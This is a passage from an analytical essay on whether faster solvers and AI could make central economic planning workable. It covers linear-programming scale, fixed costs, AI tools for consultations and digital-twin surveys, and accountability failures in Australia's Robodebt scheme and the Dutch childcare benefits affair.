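In 2012, a good commercial program could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, which is about one variable for each of the 12 million Soviet products. Shalizi generously assumed that a calculation of that size would take one second. But planners also have to specify where each product is, and with a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, which would take 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. He reckoned it would take about half a century of hardware improvements alone to bring the time back down to a second.

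Accepting a less exact plan saves little computation, because the amount needed depends on the error only through its logarithm. Tolerating an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the work. Announcing prices instead of quantities, as Fedorenko's institute wanted, doesn't help either, because finding the right prices is as hard as finding the plan.

Splitting up the economy would greatly reduce the computing time. A thousand separate problems of 12 million variables, at one second each, would take about 17 minutes. But industries compete for the same workers and materials, so their plans aren't separate. If planners ignored these connections, each part would act much like a firm, and the planners would need a market or something similar to coordinate the parts.

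### Cockshott's shortcut

Some readers replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown that planning was feasible. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990), he had argued that most of the data in a planning table was unnecessary. A table showing how much of each of a million products goes into every other has a trillion entries. But a product might have only a hundred direct inputs, so the table is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero, and a computer needs to store only the other 100 million.

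Cockshott also accepted a nearly optimal plan. His program starts by dividing resources at random among the industries that use them. It finds which input limits each industry's output and removes the surplus of its other inputs. It then scores each product against its target, with a heavy penalty for a shortfall and a small reward for a surplus, and moves resources from high-scoring products to low-scoring ones. It repeats this until the scores stop improving much. He estimated that a million products would take at most 100 billion steps, which computers at the time could easily handle. A billion products would take only about 1,500 times as long.

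Shalizi (2012) answered in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that Cockshott's problem was much easier than the one Shalizi had described. Cockshott took the target outputs as given and assumed a single way of making each product, with inputs in fixed proportions. Once planners have settled these things, most of the remaining work is adding up, and mathematicians have had quick methods for it since the early nineteenth century. In the steel and coal example, each correction is a twentieth of the one before, so a few rounds are enough.

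Planning becomes harder when factories can make a product in several ways. Suppose a bakery can use a coal oven, which needs more labor, or an electric one, which needs more copper. The better choice depends on how scarce labor and copper are, which depends on what every other industry chooses. Twenty choices like this give about a million combinations. Linear programming doesn't have to try them all, but it requires much more computation than adding up inputs.

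Shalizi is right about the main difference, though he slightly understates what Cockshott's program can do, since it does share out limited stocks. Later models also let the computer choose among production methods. Dapprich and Greenwood report that solving time with the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the area of possible plans, grew roughly as the cube of the problem's size. Cockshott projected in 2019 that a supercomputer using his own method could produce a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. He was extrapolating from small test economies, and a plan for individual firms and places would be much harder to compute.

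Lange's claim holds up fairly well for balancing alone. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) used a desktop computer to balance invented economies with up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, each in under 20 seconds.

Estimates for harder problems range from minutes to quintillions of years because people make different assumptions about what the planner has to decide. In 2013 the economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years to distribute 80,000 goods among six billion people. Allin Cottrell, who has written with Cockshott, estimated that one machine could do it in about five minutes. In *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (2023), Cwik and Engelhardt accept that the 2013 method was inefficient but object that Cottrell ignored how goods affect each other's value, as a baseball affects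 the value of a bat. They calculate that a leading supercomputer would need 108,529 years to handle 373 million goods and 8.2 billion consumers.

That figure assumes that every good affects the value of every other, but most goods have almost no effect on each other. If each good affected only a hundred others, the same calculation would take about 11 days. The original figure also assumes that the planner decides what every consumer in the world receives, whereas Cockshott and Cottrell would let people choose consumer goods at prices that adjust to demand.

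### Solvers in 2026

Shalizi's formula describes interior-point methods, which became practical in the 1980s and search through the interior of the set of possible plans. They need few steps, but each step can use an enormous amount of memory. Newer methods take many more steps, each requiring little computation. These steps mostly multiply and add the nonzero entries in the table, so a table with mostly zeros makes a plan easier to optimize as well as to balance. Graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, are very good at this work.

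These methods keep a trial plan and a trial set of shadow prices, and use each to correct the other. In the clothing factory example, a coat is worth 3 points and a pair of boots 2. Suppose the trial prices are 1 for labor and 0.2 for material. The inputs for a coat then cost 2.2 points and those for boots 1.6, so the program raises the output of both. Soon the plan uses more labor than the factory has, so the program raises the price of labor until it settles at 1.4, where both products break even. This is close to Lange's trial and error, but the adjustment happens in the calculation, so it causes no real shortages while the prices settle.

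In *PDLP*, Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind on eleven very large problems. Within six days on one machine, it solved eight to within 1% of the best possible score. A leading commercial program's interior-point method solved three and ran out of memory on the rest.

Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, went much further by dividing each problem among several GPUs. The table shows some of their results.

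| Problem | Variables | Constraints | GPUs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented flow network | 13.6 billion | 2 million | 76 | 32 minutes |
| Route past 100 million stars | 1.2 billion | 163 million | 8 | 10 minutes |
| World shipping | 229 million | 15 million | 2 | 32 minutes |
| Heat source, easy version | 32 million | 16 million | 8 | 8 hours |
| Heat source, hard version | 32 million | 16 million | – | Not solved |

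The flow network has more variables than the plan that Shalizi expected would take a thousand years to compute. Within fourteen years, better methods and hardware had cut the time for a problem of that size to half an hour.

A Soviet plan would still be harder than the flow network. It would need 12 billion constraints, one for each of 12 million products in each of a thousand places, to keep any place from using more of a product than it has. That is more than 70 times as many constraints as in any problem in the table. If planners also considered shipping every product between every pair of places, the plan would have about 12 trillion variables. They could leave out most of those routes, but somebody would have to decide which ones to omit.

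A problem's size is also a poor guide to how long it takes to solve. The easy heat problem has about a four-hundredth as many variables as the flow network but took fifteen times as long. Extra GPUs don't always help, because they have to exchange results. On a Mediterranean shipping problem, Deza and colleagues found that four GPUs took slightly longer than one to do the same number of steps.

Approximate solutions can be risky too. Applegate and colleagues describe a model of the Irish electricity grid on which another fast method stopped after 40 seconds. Its answer broke the constraints only slightly, but the cost it reported was more than 13% below the true minimum. Although a plan that falls 1% short of the best score may be good enough, a plan that needs slightly more resources than are available can look much better than any plan people could carry out.

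### Fixed costs

Linear programming assumes that twice the output takes twice the inputs, which is often false. Shalizi gives the example of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which has a minimum cost however few passengers are on board.

Suppose two cities each need 50 tons of cement a day. Plants come in one size, which can make up to 100 tons a day and costs 100 rubles a day to run regardless of output. Shipping a ton between the cities costs 1.2 rubles. Linear programming would put half a plant in each city, for 100 rubles a day, but half a plant can't be built. Two whole plants would cost 200 rubles a day, while one plant supplying both cities would cost 100 + 50 × 1.2 = 160. The best plan that can be built therefore has one plant, even though the linear solution uses both sites.

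Checking every combination is easy with two sites, but 40 sites give about a trillion combinations. Linear programming is still useful because it gives a lower limit on what any real plan could cost. If the limit for a whole group of combinations is higher than the cost of a plan already found, the computer can discard the group. This often works well, but no known method is fast on every problem of this kind.

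Fixed costs also undermine managing by computed prices. An extra passenger on a half-empty plane costs almost nothing, so the shadow price of a seat is near zero, and an airline that charged that price couldn't pay for the flight. Fixed costs cause problems in markets too, since economies of scale can lead to monopolies.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no choices that satisfy a long list of simple conditions, must grow exponentially with the number of choices.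 People can no longer use it to argue that planning with fixed costs must take exponential time, but the refutation doesn't make such planning fast. For example, 2^√*n* grows more slowly than an exponential, but for a million choices it has 302 digits. Whether a fast method exists depends on the P versus NP question, which is still open. The refutation makes little difference to ordinary linear programming, which already had efficient methods.

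### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with two kinds of market in an invented economy of 150 sectors. The score combined eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and rights violations. Over ten versions of the economy, the mean loss was 0.1018 for the planner and 0.2679 and 0.3072 for the two markets. The planner won every time, even when a program searched for conditions that would make it lose.

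Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as evidence for planning, and lists design choices that favored the planner:

- The simulation assigned 140 firms to sectors at random and let no new ones enter. In a typical version, 40.7% of sectors had no firm at all.
- The planner used the full table of which industries supply which, while the firms did not. (This may also have helped the firms, which could produce without buying inputs.)
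- The planner had a rule that gave priority to essential goods, and the score penalized shortages of those goods. The markets had no such rule.
- The simulation fixed the planner's rights violations at zero.
- Most of the economies in the final test were of the same types as the earlier ones.

The missing firms alone make the comparison unfair. In a simulated fuel crisis, about 8% of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 67% in the better-performing market, but a real government could use reserves or rationing without planning the whole economy. The planner also knew each sector's true capacity and could estimate demand to within about 3%. Real planners would have to rely on reports from managers who may have reasons to lie.

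Fernández Salguero concludes that computing power is not the binding constraint. The simulation supports this conclusion for balancing, since a separate test with 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second. The simulation doesn't show that a computer could optimize a detailed national plan with fixed costs.

### What faster computing changes

Computing power limited Soviet planning, because no machine of the time could have optimized a plan for millions of products. But that limit doesn't explain why officials blocked OGAS, or why Chilean managers seldom acted on Cyberstride's warnings.

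Faster solvers remove much of the need to group products together, as Soviet planners did with steel tubes. They also let planners recalculate when a flood closes a railway. A government could test the advice it receives by running the solver many times with slightly different figures and checking which recommendations stay the same. At ten minutes a run, a thousand runs take about a week.

Officials need some idea of how wrong their figures might be, and a manager who is hiding capacity won't tell them. As Shalizi observed in 2012, there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to the planners. A faster computer also can't choose the weights in the objective or supply the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central office could collect. It doesn't make the data arrive sooner either, so if factory reports take a month to reach the ministry, cutting the calculation from a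 day to a minute barely makes the plan more up to date.

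## Can AI gather the local knowledge that planners lacked?

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that central planners would always lack the prices they needed, however fast they could calculate. Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, argued that faster calculation also could not give them the knowledge that only people on the spot have. AI affects these two arguments differently.

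### Mises and the missing prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Mises accepted that people in a socialist state could still trade consumer goods. If smokers swap one cigar for five cigarettes, officials learn how smokers value one against the other. But the state owns every machine and mine, so nobody buys or sells these, and they have no prices. A government might know that it prefers 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, but it could not work out the cheapest way to make the wine, because it would have no common unit for adding up the labor, steel and land that each method uses.

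Kantorovich's shadow prices put a value on machines and materials that nobody sells, so Mises was wrong that economic calculation without a market is impossible in principle. But planners would have to collect a huge amount of information before they could calculate these prices.

Mises also noted that a state enterprise in a market economy can use the prices around it. Britain, Albania and the United Arab Emirates all have markets, so their AI advisers can look up the price of steel. Prices help less with many things governments care about. Mises gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. Its accounts could include the lost tourist income but not the lost beauty.

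### Hayek and the person on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked where planners' information would come from. Much of it concerns passing circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty. Thousands of people each know a little of it, and it soon goes out of date. Planners use statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, though those differences may matter for a particular decision.

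Hayek concluded that people on the spot should make the decisions. They learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to know why. A market price forms as people act on what they know, so nobody has to collect all the information first, as planners would to calculate a shadow price.

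In 1945 a central office could use little besides statistical tables. It can now take in letters, photographs and live sensor readings, so it has less need to group unlike things together. How much this helps depends on the kind of knowledge planners need.

### Four kinds of local knowledge

The bus town has examples of four kinds:

- **Recorded but scattered.** The hospital has a list of when its shifts end, but the council has never compared it with the bus timetable.
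- **Unrecorded but sayable.** A hillside passenger gave up on the bus because it arrives two minutes after her train leaves. She would say so if someone asked.
- **Tacit.** A driver can feel when the hill road is too icy, but can't fully explain how.
- **Not yet existing.** Nobody knows how many people would use a night bus. The possible passengers don't know either, because they have never had to decide.

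Scattered records are the easiest kind of local knowledge to collect, and companies were collecting them long before modern AI. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. By 1991 its system was generating orders for each store automatically. Headquarters could see surplus stock, one of Hayek's examples of local knowledge, from hundreds of miles away. AI extends this kind of collection to scanned documents and records in incompatible formats. For governments, the harder problems are likely to be agencies that won't share their data, as with OGAS, and officials who falsify it.

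Tacit knowledge is harder to gather, but a machine can sometimes learn a skill from recordings of people using it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention driving data and transcripts of expert workers' conversations. A farmer's work leaves few such recordings. Recordings from one place may also mislead in another, because the practical skill that Scott called metis is often specific to a place.

### Asking the public

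Language models make it much cheaper to ask people what they know and to read all the answers. British government departments are using them for public consultations, in which anyone can comment on a proposed policy.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tests a tool that finds the main themes in consultation responses and marks which themes each response mentions. In a blind test where human analysts and the AI worked separately, the AI found 124 of the analysts' 165 themes (75%) overall and 57% on its worst question. About half of the AI's own themes matched none of the analysts'. Some may have been real points that the analysts missed and others may have been trivial or invented, but the test provided no way to distinguish them.

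On live consultations, reviewers started from the AI's list of themes and corrected it. The original list contained 90% of the themes they settled on. The department acknowledges that seeing the AI's answer first may have influenced the reviewers. Better models may explain part of the rise from 75% to 90%, but 75% is probably a fairer estimate of what the AI finds by itself.

The tool also looks for rare but important points, which the department calls "golden insights". The department tested this feature only on live consultations, where reviewers read a random sample of responses. Such a sample is a poor way to check whether the tool has missed a rare point. If five of 10,000 responses mention a dangerous junction and reviewers read 200, they have about a 10% chance of seeing even one of the five.

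Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger test, on a consultation about disability benefits. Reviewers checked the themes that Consult assigned to 87,738 responses. The evaluators measured agreement with a score called F1, which falls when the AI misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If the AI picks two themes and the reviewer keeps both and adds a third, F1 is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. The incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

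The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because every reviewer started from Consult's answers. Suppose two reviewers each change a quarter of the answers, with no overlap. Each then agrees with Consult on 75% of the answers but with the other reviewer on only 50%, whether Consult's answers were good or bad.

In the main part of the test, 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200, made a real point that fitted none of the listed themes. The incubator found this reassuring, since it meant no common theme was missing. But a ministry looking for local knowledge would want to read those responses first. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries also tend to underrepresent minority positions.

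Despite these problems, the tools are useful. The transport department's tool processes every response, whereas human teams sometimes read only a sample of a large consultation. The department estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70% of the cost and time. According to the government's guidance page *Consult* (2026), demand for that tool exceeds capacity, and a full rollout across government is planned for 2027. There is fairly good evidence that AI can count common opinions, but much less that it can find the one resident who knows why a plan won't work.

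### When would central control be better?

Whether the center can collect local knowledge is a separate question from whether it should use that knowledge to make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model that second choice using firms. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and local managers. Both can make efforts that no contract could specify, such as learning what a neighborhood likes to eat. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the model to work out who should own the cafés so that everyone has good reason to make those efforts.

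Two numbers matter most. Local autonomy, *α*, is the share of an effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters. The coordination gain, *λ*, is how many times more the effort is worth when headquarters runs the cafés together.

Suppose there are two cafés, and an hour spent learning local tastes adds $6 to what one manager and headquarters can earn with her café. If *α* is 0.2, the hour would add $1.20 if she worked alone. The model divides earnings according to what each party adds to every group it could join. This gives her a sixth of the $6 and half of the $1.20. (She also gets a share of what all three parties earn together, which is the same whoever owns the cafés.)

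- If she owns her café, the hour earns her 6/6 + 1.20/2 = $1.60.
- If headquarters owns both cafés, she can't work alone, but the hour is now worth 6*λ* dollars to her and headquarters together. She earns 6*λ*/6 = *λ* dollars.

Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to learn if *λ* is above 1.6. For any level of autonomy, the condition is

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't, so meeting this condition guarantees that central ownership produces more. Central ownership can also produce more below the threshold if headquarters' efforts are valuable enough.

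This calculation assumes that headquarters can run the second café without its manager. If only that manager has the necessary knowledge, owning the second café adds nothing to what headquarters and the first manager can do together. The first manager then earns $1 for her hour under central ownership and still earns $1.60 under local ownership. Local ownership is better no matter how large the possible gain from coordination, which is Hayek's argument in mathematical form. AI can reverse this result by making the knowledge transferable.

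AI also lets headquarters keep track of more cafés at once. If it can handle only *K* of *N* similar cafés, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and *α* still at 0.2, the gain has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can handle them all.

#### Evidence from firms

Mrs. Fields Cookies is an early example of this kind of centralization. In the 1980s its headquarters used software to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to concentration among American retailers, where the four largest firms' share has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. They cite other studies finding that firms grow larger when they invest heavily in information technology.

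Most of this happened before modern AI, so it is evidence about computers in general. A large company can also leave decisions to its branches, so bigger firms aren't necessarily more centralized.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons why decisions might stay local. People still read faces and handle objects better than machines in some settings, and AI may do badly in rare situations with little data. A distant controller may react too slowly, especially when conditions change fast. Laws may require a human to decide, or people may prefer one, such as a judge at a sentencing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to matter less as AI improves. AI could also bring knowledge from the centre to local bodies, so that a small council with a good model might do analysis that only a national ministry could do before.

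Governments should apply the model cautiously. Its parties agree on who will own what and can measure success in money, whereas citizens often can't refuse a ministry's plan and may disagree about what counts as success. The two numbers still help in comparing policies. The coordination gain is probably large for a railway timetable, where one late train delays others, and small for deciding how a teacher should explain fractions.

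### Knowledge nobody has yet

In the model, local knowledge already exists and only has to be transmitted. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Hayek was at least as concerned with how markets create information and adapt to change. Acemoglu doubts that even an all-powerful language model could cope with knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics". He seems too pessimistic about knowledge that people can put into writing, but his point about new information is good, since a town, for example, can't collect figures on demand for a night bus before it has run one.

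Acemoglu also warns about concentrated power. He argues that Stalin had enough information to prevent the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s but used it to take as much grain as possible. He worries about concentrated private power too, because a few AI companies could end up supplying much of the world's information.

The economist Lynne Kiesling distinguishes computation from economic calculation in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. Economic calculation means judging what people give up by using something one way instead of another. This depends on what they care about, which a machine has no way to know without human input. A planner could get that input by asking people about their preferences, so Kiesling's objection is strongest where people don't know what they would give up until they have to choose.

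*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a recent preprint in the same Austrian tradition, goes further and argues that language models compress patterns from data that markets produced, and that only competitive bidding reveals what people would give up. Its data on 127 AI companies show which companies survive, not whether an AI could plan an economy. The argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace markets, because the planner would lose its source of new data, but it matters less for an AI adviser in a country that keeps its markets.

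Robson and Tosi argue in *AI and Political Economy* that central planning by AI is impossible because a planner would have to track everyone's changing thoughts and model other AIs. This requirement is too strict, since a baker can predict how much bread a town will buy without knowing what each customer is thinking. But forecasting could well become harder if households and firms use AI agents that react to the planner's decisions.

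#### Simulated survey respondents

Some companies and researchers hope to predict people's choices with digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that has information about a real person and answers questions as that person would. A ministry could then ask thousands of twins about a policy before announcing it.

Peng, Gui and colleagues ran the largest direct test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They gave each digital twin a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the twin and the person the same new questions. Their 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics to luxury goods. An answer one point off on a seven-point scale counts as 83% accurate.

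| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Only age, income, party and other basic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The detailed answers added almost nothing to accuracy. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins predict who will give higher or lower answers, but at 0.20 it is still weak. The twins' average answers were also unreliable. Peng and colleagues calculate that they were about as far off as the average from a survey of ten real people. Adding more twins can't fix this, because the twins tend to share errors.

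Other tests suggest that twins do best on questions people have already answered many times. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one method came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on President Trump's approval, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The firm that published these results sells surveys of real people, but academic studies have found similar limits. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models people's survey answers from before 2023 and compared the models' predictions with later answers. The models predicted overall results, especially for stable attitudes, better than they predicted individuals'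 answers.

Some results are better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites twins based on interviews, which predicted people's answers to a long-running American survey 83% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers. Twins based only on basic facts about each person reached 74%. Peng and colleagues suspect that models may have seen such well-known questions in training, which would make the results less relevant to a new policy.

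Even if the average is right, twins can hide disagreement. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared real and simulated people's policy choices in Chile, France and Brazil, and found that the simulated people had a much narrower range of preferences. A minister relying on them could miss a small group that a policy would badly hurt. Twins can also exaggerate differences between groups, as Smith found for the Pew Research Center in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). Smith's main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), found particularly large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

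These results fit Acemoglu's argument fairly well. The models predict opinions best when similar opinions are already in the record, but governments most need predictions on questions where the record has little to draw on. The council would probably learn more about the night bus from a month's trial than from any number of simulated passengers.

### Why people might keep quiet

Hayek wrote that some knowledge is usable only with its holder's "active coöperation". People can have good reasons to refuse. Soviet managers hid what their factories could produce to avoid higher targets. The café manager has a similar reason, because part of her income comes from being able to run the café without headquarters, which may not need her once it has her knowledge. In the model, headquarters can compensate her when they agree on who owns the café, but a company that records an employee's calls to train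 an AI may never make her such an offer.

Citizens may keep quiet too. Someone who survives on disability benefits plus undeclared help from relatives knows a lot about whether the benefits are enough, but may not want to tell the ministry that pays them.

Knowledge can also fail to reach decision-makers even when everyone is honest. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) explains how this happens in software companies. An engineer may know that a system keeps deleted data for 72 hours but see this as a technical detail, not a privacy problem. If she does raise it, managers may discount her opinion because privacy isn't her job. AI could help with the first problem by checking what technical notes mean for users. It would help less when managers discount a warning.

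### Does local skill decay?

People have to keep updating local knowledge, and they do it largely by making decisions and seeing what happens. The co-founder of the cookie chain Mrs. Fields said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". A manager who never decides how much dough to mix has little reason to learn what times customers come in.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people may invest less in their own knowledge as control moves to the center, but their model also allows for the opposite. When the coordination gain is above the threshold, managers have more reason to learn because headquarters can make better use of each discovery. Below it, central control may still outperform local control because of headquarters' own efforts, even though managers learn less. The warning rests on theory, so it is hard to say how much skill people would lose or how quickly.

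The loss of local skill could go unnoticed for years, because a central system that works well rarely needs it. The loss would matter most in a crisis, when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. The AI could also learn less in ordinary times. If every café follows the same plan, no manager tries an odd recipe that turns out to sell, and the AI can learn only from the results of its own choices.

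## Who answers when the advice is wrong?

When local people lose the skill to work without a central system, fewer of them can notice its mistakes, so it matters more who answers for those mistakes. Accountability for a decision means that an identifiable person or body must explain it, others can force a correction, and the decision-maker suffers some consequence if it was bad.

In the bus town, a hillside passenger can ask the council why her bus comes less often. She can appeal if the answer is poor, and councillors who ignore enough passengers may lose their seats. Each of these safeguards is weak without the others, because an explanation alone doesn't restore her service, and councillors with safe seats have less reason to explain their decisions.

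Better information can't substitute for accountability. If Stalin already knew enough to prevent the Ukrainian famine, as Acemoglu argued in Project Syndicate, a more accurate forecast would only have helped him find more grain to take. The starving peasants had no way to hold him responsible for the decision.

Democracies have elections, courts and newspapers to hold governments accountable when the advice they act on is wrong. Even so, Australia and the Netherlands ran partly automated systems that for years wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people.

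### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the system treated the difference as unreported income. The department then demanded repayment unless the person could show otherwise.

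Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she has no other income. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If that is too much to qualify for the benefit, the system concludes that she must repay

13 × 500 = A$6,500.

She owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps with old payslips, because the department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year.

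Income averaging works for people with steady wages, but many people on benefits don't have them, and seeing this problem didn't require a better computer. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that students were badly exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) puts the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

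In November 2014, before Australia's Robodebt scheme started, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging income "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The proposal that reached a cabinet committee the following March mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016 the criticism was public. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system was lawful, but a senior official had misled the investigators. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law, almost five years after the first advice.

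When people appealed, a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its significant first decisions on social security, and that officials report important rulings to their superiors. Without such measures, an appeals system can correct individual errors while leaving in place the rule that causes them.

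#### Who paid for it

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court judge approved an A$112 million settlement on top of refunds. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He wrote that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, with A$475 million in compensation, that also covered a claim of misfeasance in public office, meaning the deliberate or reckless misuse of official power.

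SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include the withdrawn debts, which the government had no right to collect.

Few individuals faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corruption. One of them was Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the cabinet committee approved the scheme and later became prime minister.

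The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that such a commission can force people to answer questions, but prosecutors can't use those answers against them. This protection helped Australia get a much fuller explanation, but it also made punishment less likely.

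### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance toward childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which parents who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the entire allowance.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the allowance covers 80%. A family receives €8,000 and should add €2,000, but can prove it paid only €1,500. Under a proportional rule, the family would be entitled to 80% of the €9,500 it can prove it spent, or €7,600, so it would repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it had to repay the full €8,000.

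From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score families' applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of applicants' nationality was discriminatory. The model made some families more likely than others to face a very harsh rule, although it didn't set their debts.

Many parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but more than 40,000 had qualified as victims by 2025. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and the total cost is in the billions of euros.

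Warnings were ignored here too. In 2014 the authority stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used one childminding agency. An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, and the National Ombudsman recommended compensation that August, but the authority resisted. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents often couldn't win their cases in court.

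In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and tax officials. The government resigned the next month, shortly before a scheduled election. Mark Rutte's party won that election and he remained prime minister. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, but the data protection authority fined it €2.75 million, which in effect moved money from one part of the state to another.

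### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which draws heavily on Stafford Beer, the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sinks" for arrangements that let an organization make decisions for which nobody answers. When an airline bumps a passenger from an overbooked flight, the passenger complains to an employee at the gate who didn't write the policy, can't change it, and has no good way to tell the manager who could. The manager never meets the passenger, so the complaint, a pain signal in Beer's terms, never reaches a level that can act on it.

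It is partly useful that staff don't answer for the rules they apply. Clerks who can't make exceptions can't take bribes to make them, and staff would never finish their work if they had to defend a policy to everyone it disappointed. This becomes dangerous when complaints can't reach anybody with the power to change the rule. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials could point to the law and the courts could defer to the tax authority.

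AI makes it easy to unintentionally create an accountability sink, a system in which no one can be held responsible for a decision. The minister can say the model recommended the policy, the supplier can say the ministry set the objective, and the reviewing official can say the recommendation looked reasonable. *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025) notes that most AI scandals in government haven't really been about the technology, and that programmers can't explain how they happened. Those scandals happened because institutions were unprepared for the software or neglected their own duties.

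Their book includes a case from Gothenburg, where a faulty algorithm assigned children to schools. It measured distances in a straight line, even though a wide river runs through the city. The researcher Charlotta Kronblad took the city to court and lost, because the court required her to prove that the system was at fault. A city can hardly explain a decision if neither the parents nor the judge examines how the software made it.

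### Do officials correct bad advice?

Governments usually promise that a person will make the final decision. Vinge and Fjaestad doubt that this promise means much, because individual employees often find it hard to reject the system's proposals. They don't test this claim, but other researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on the question.

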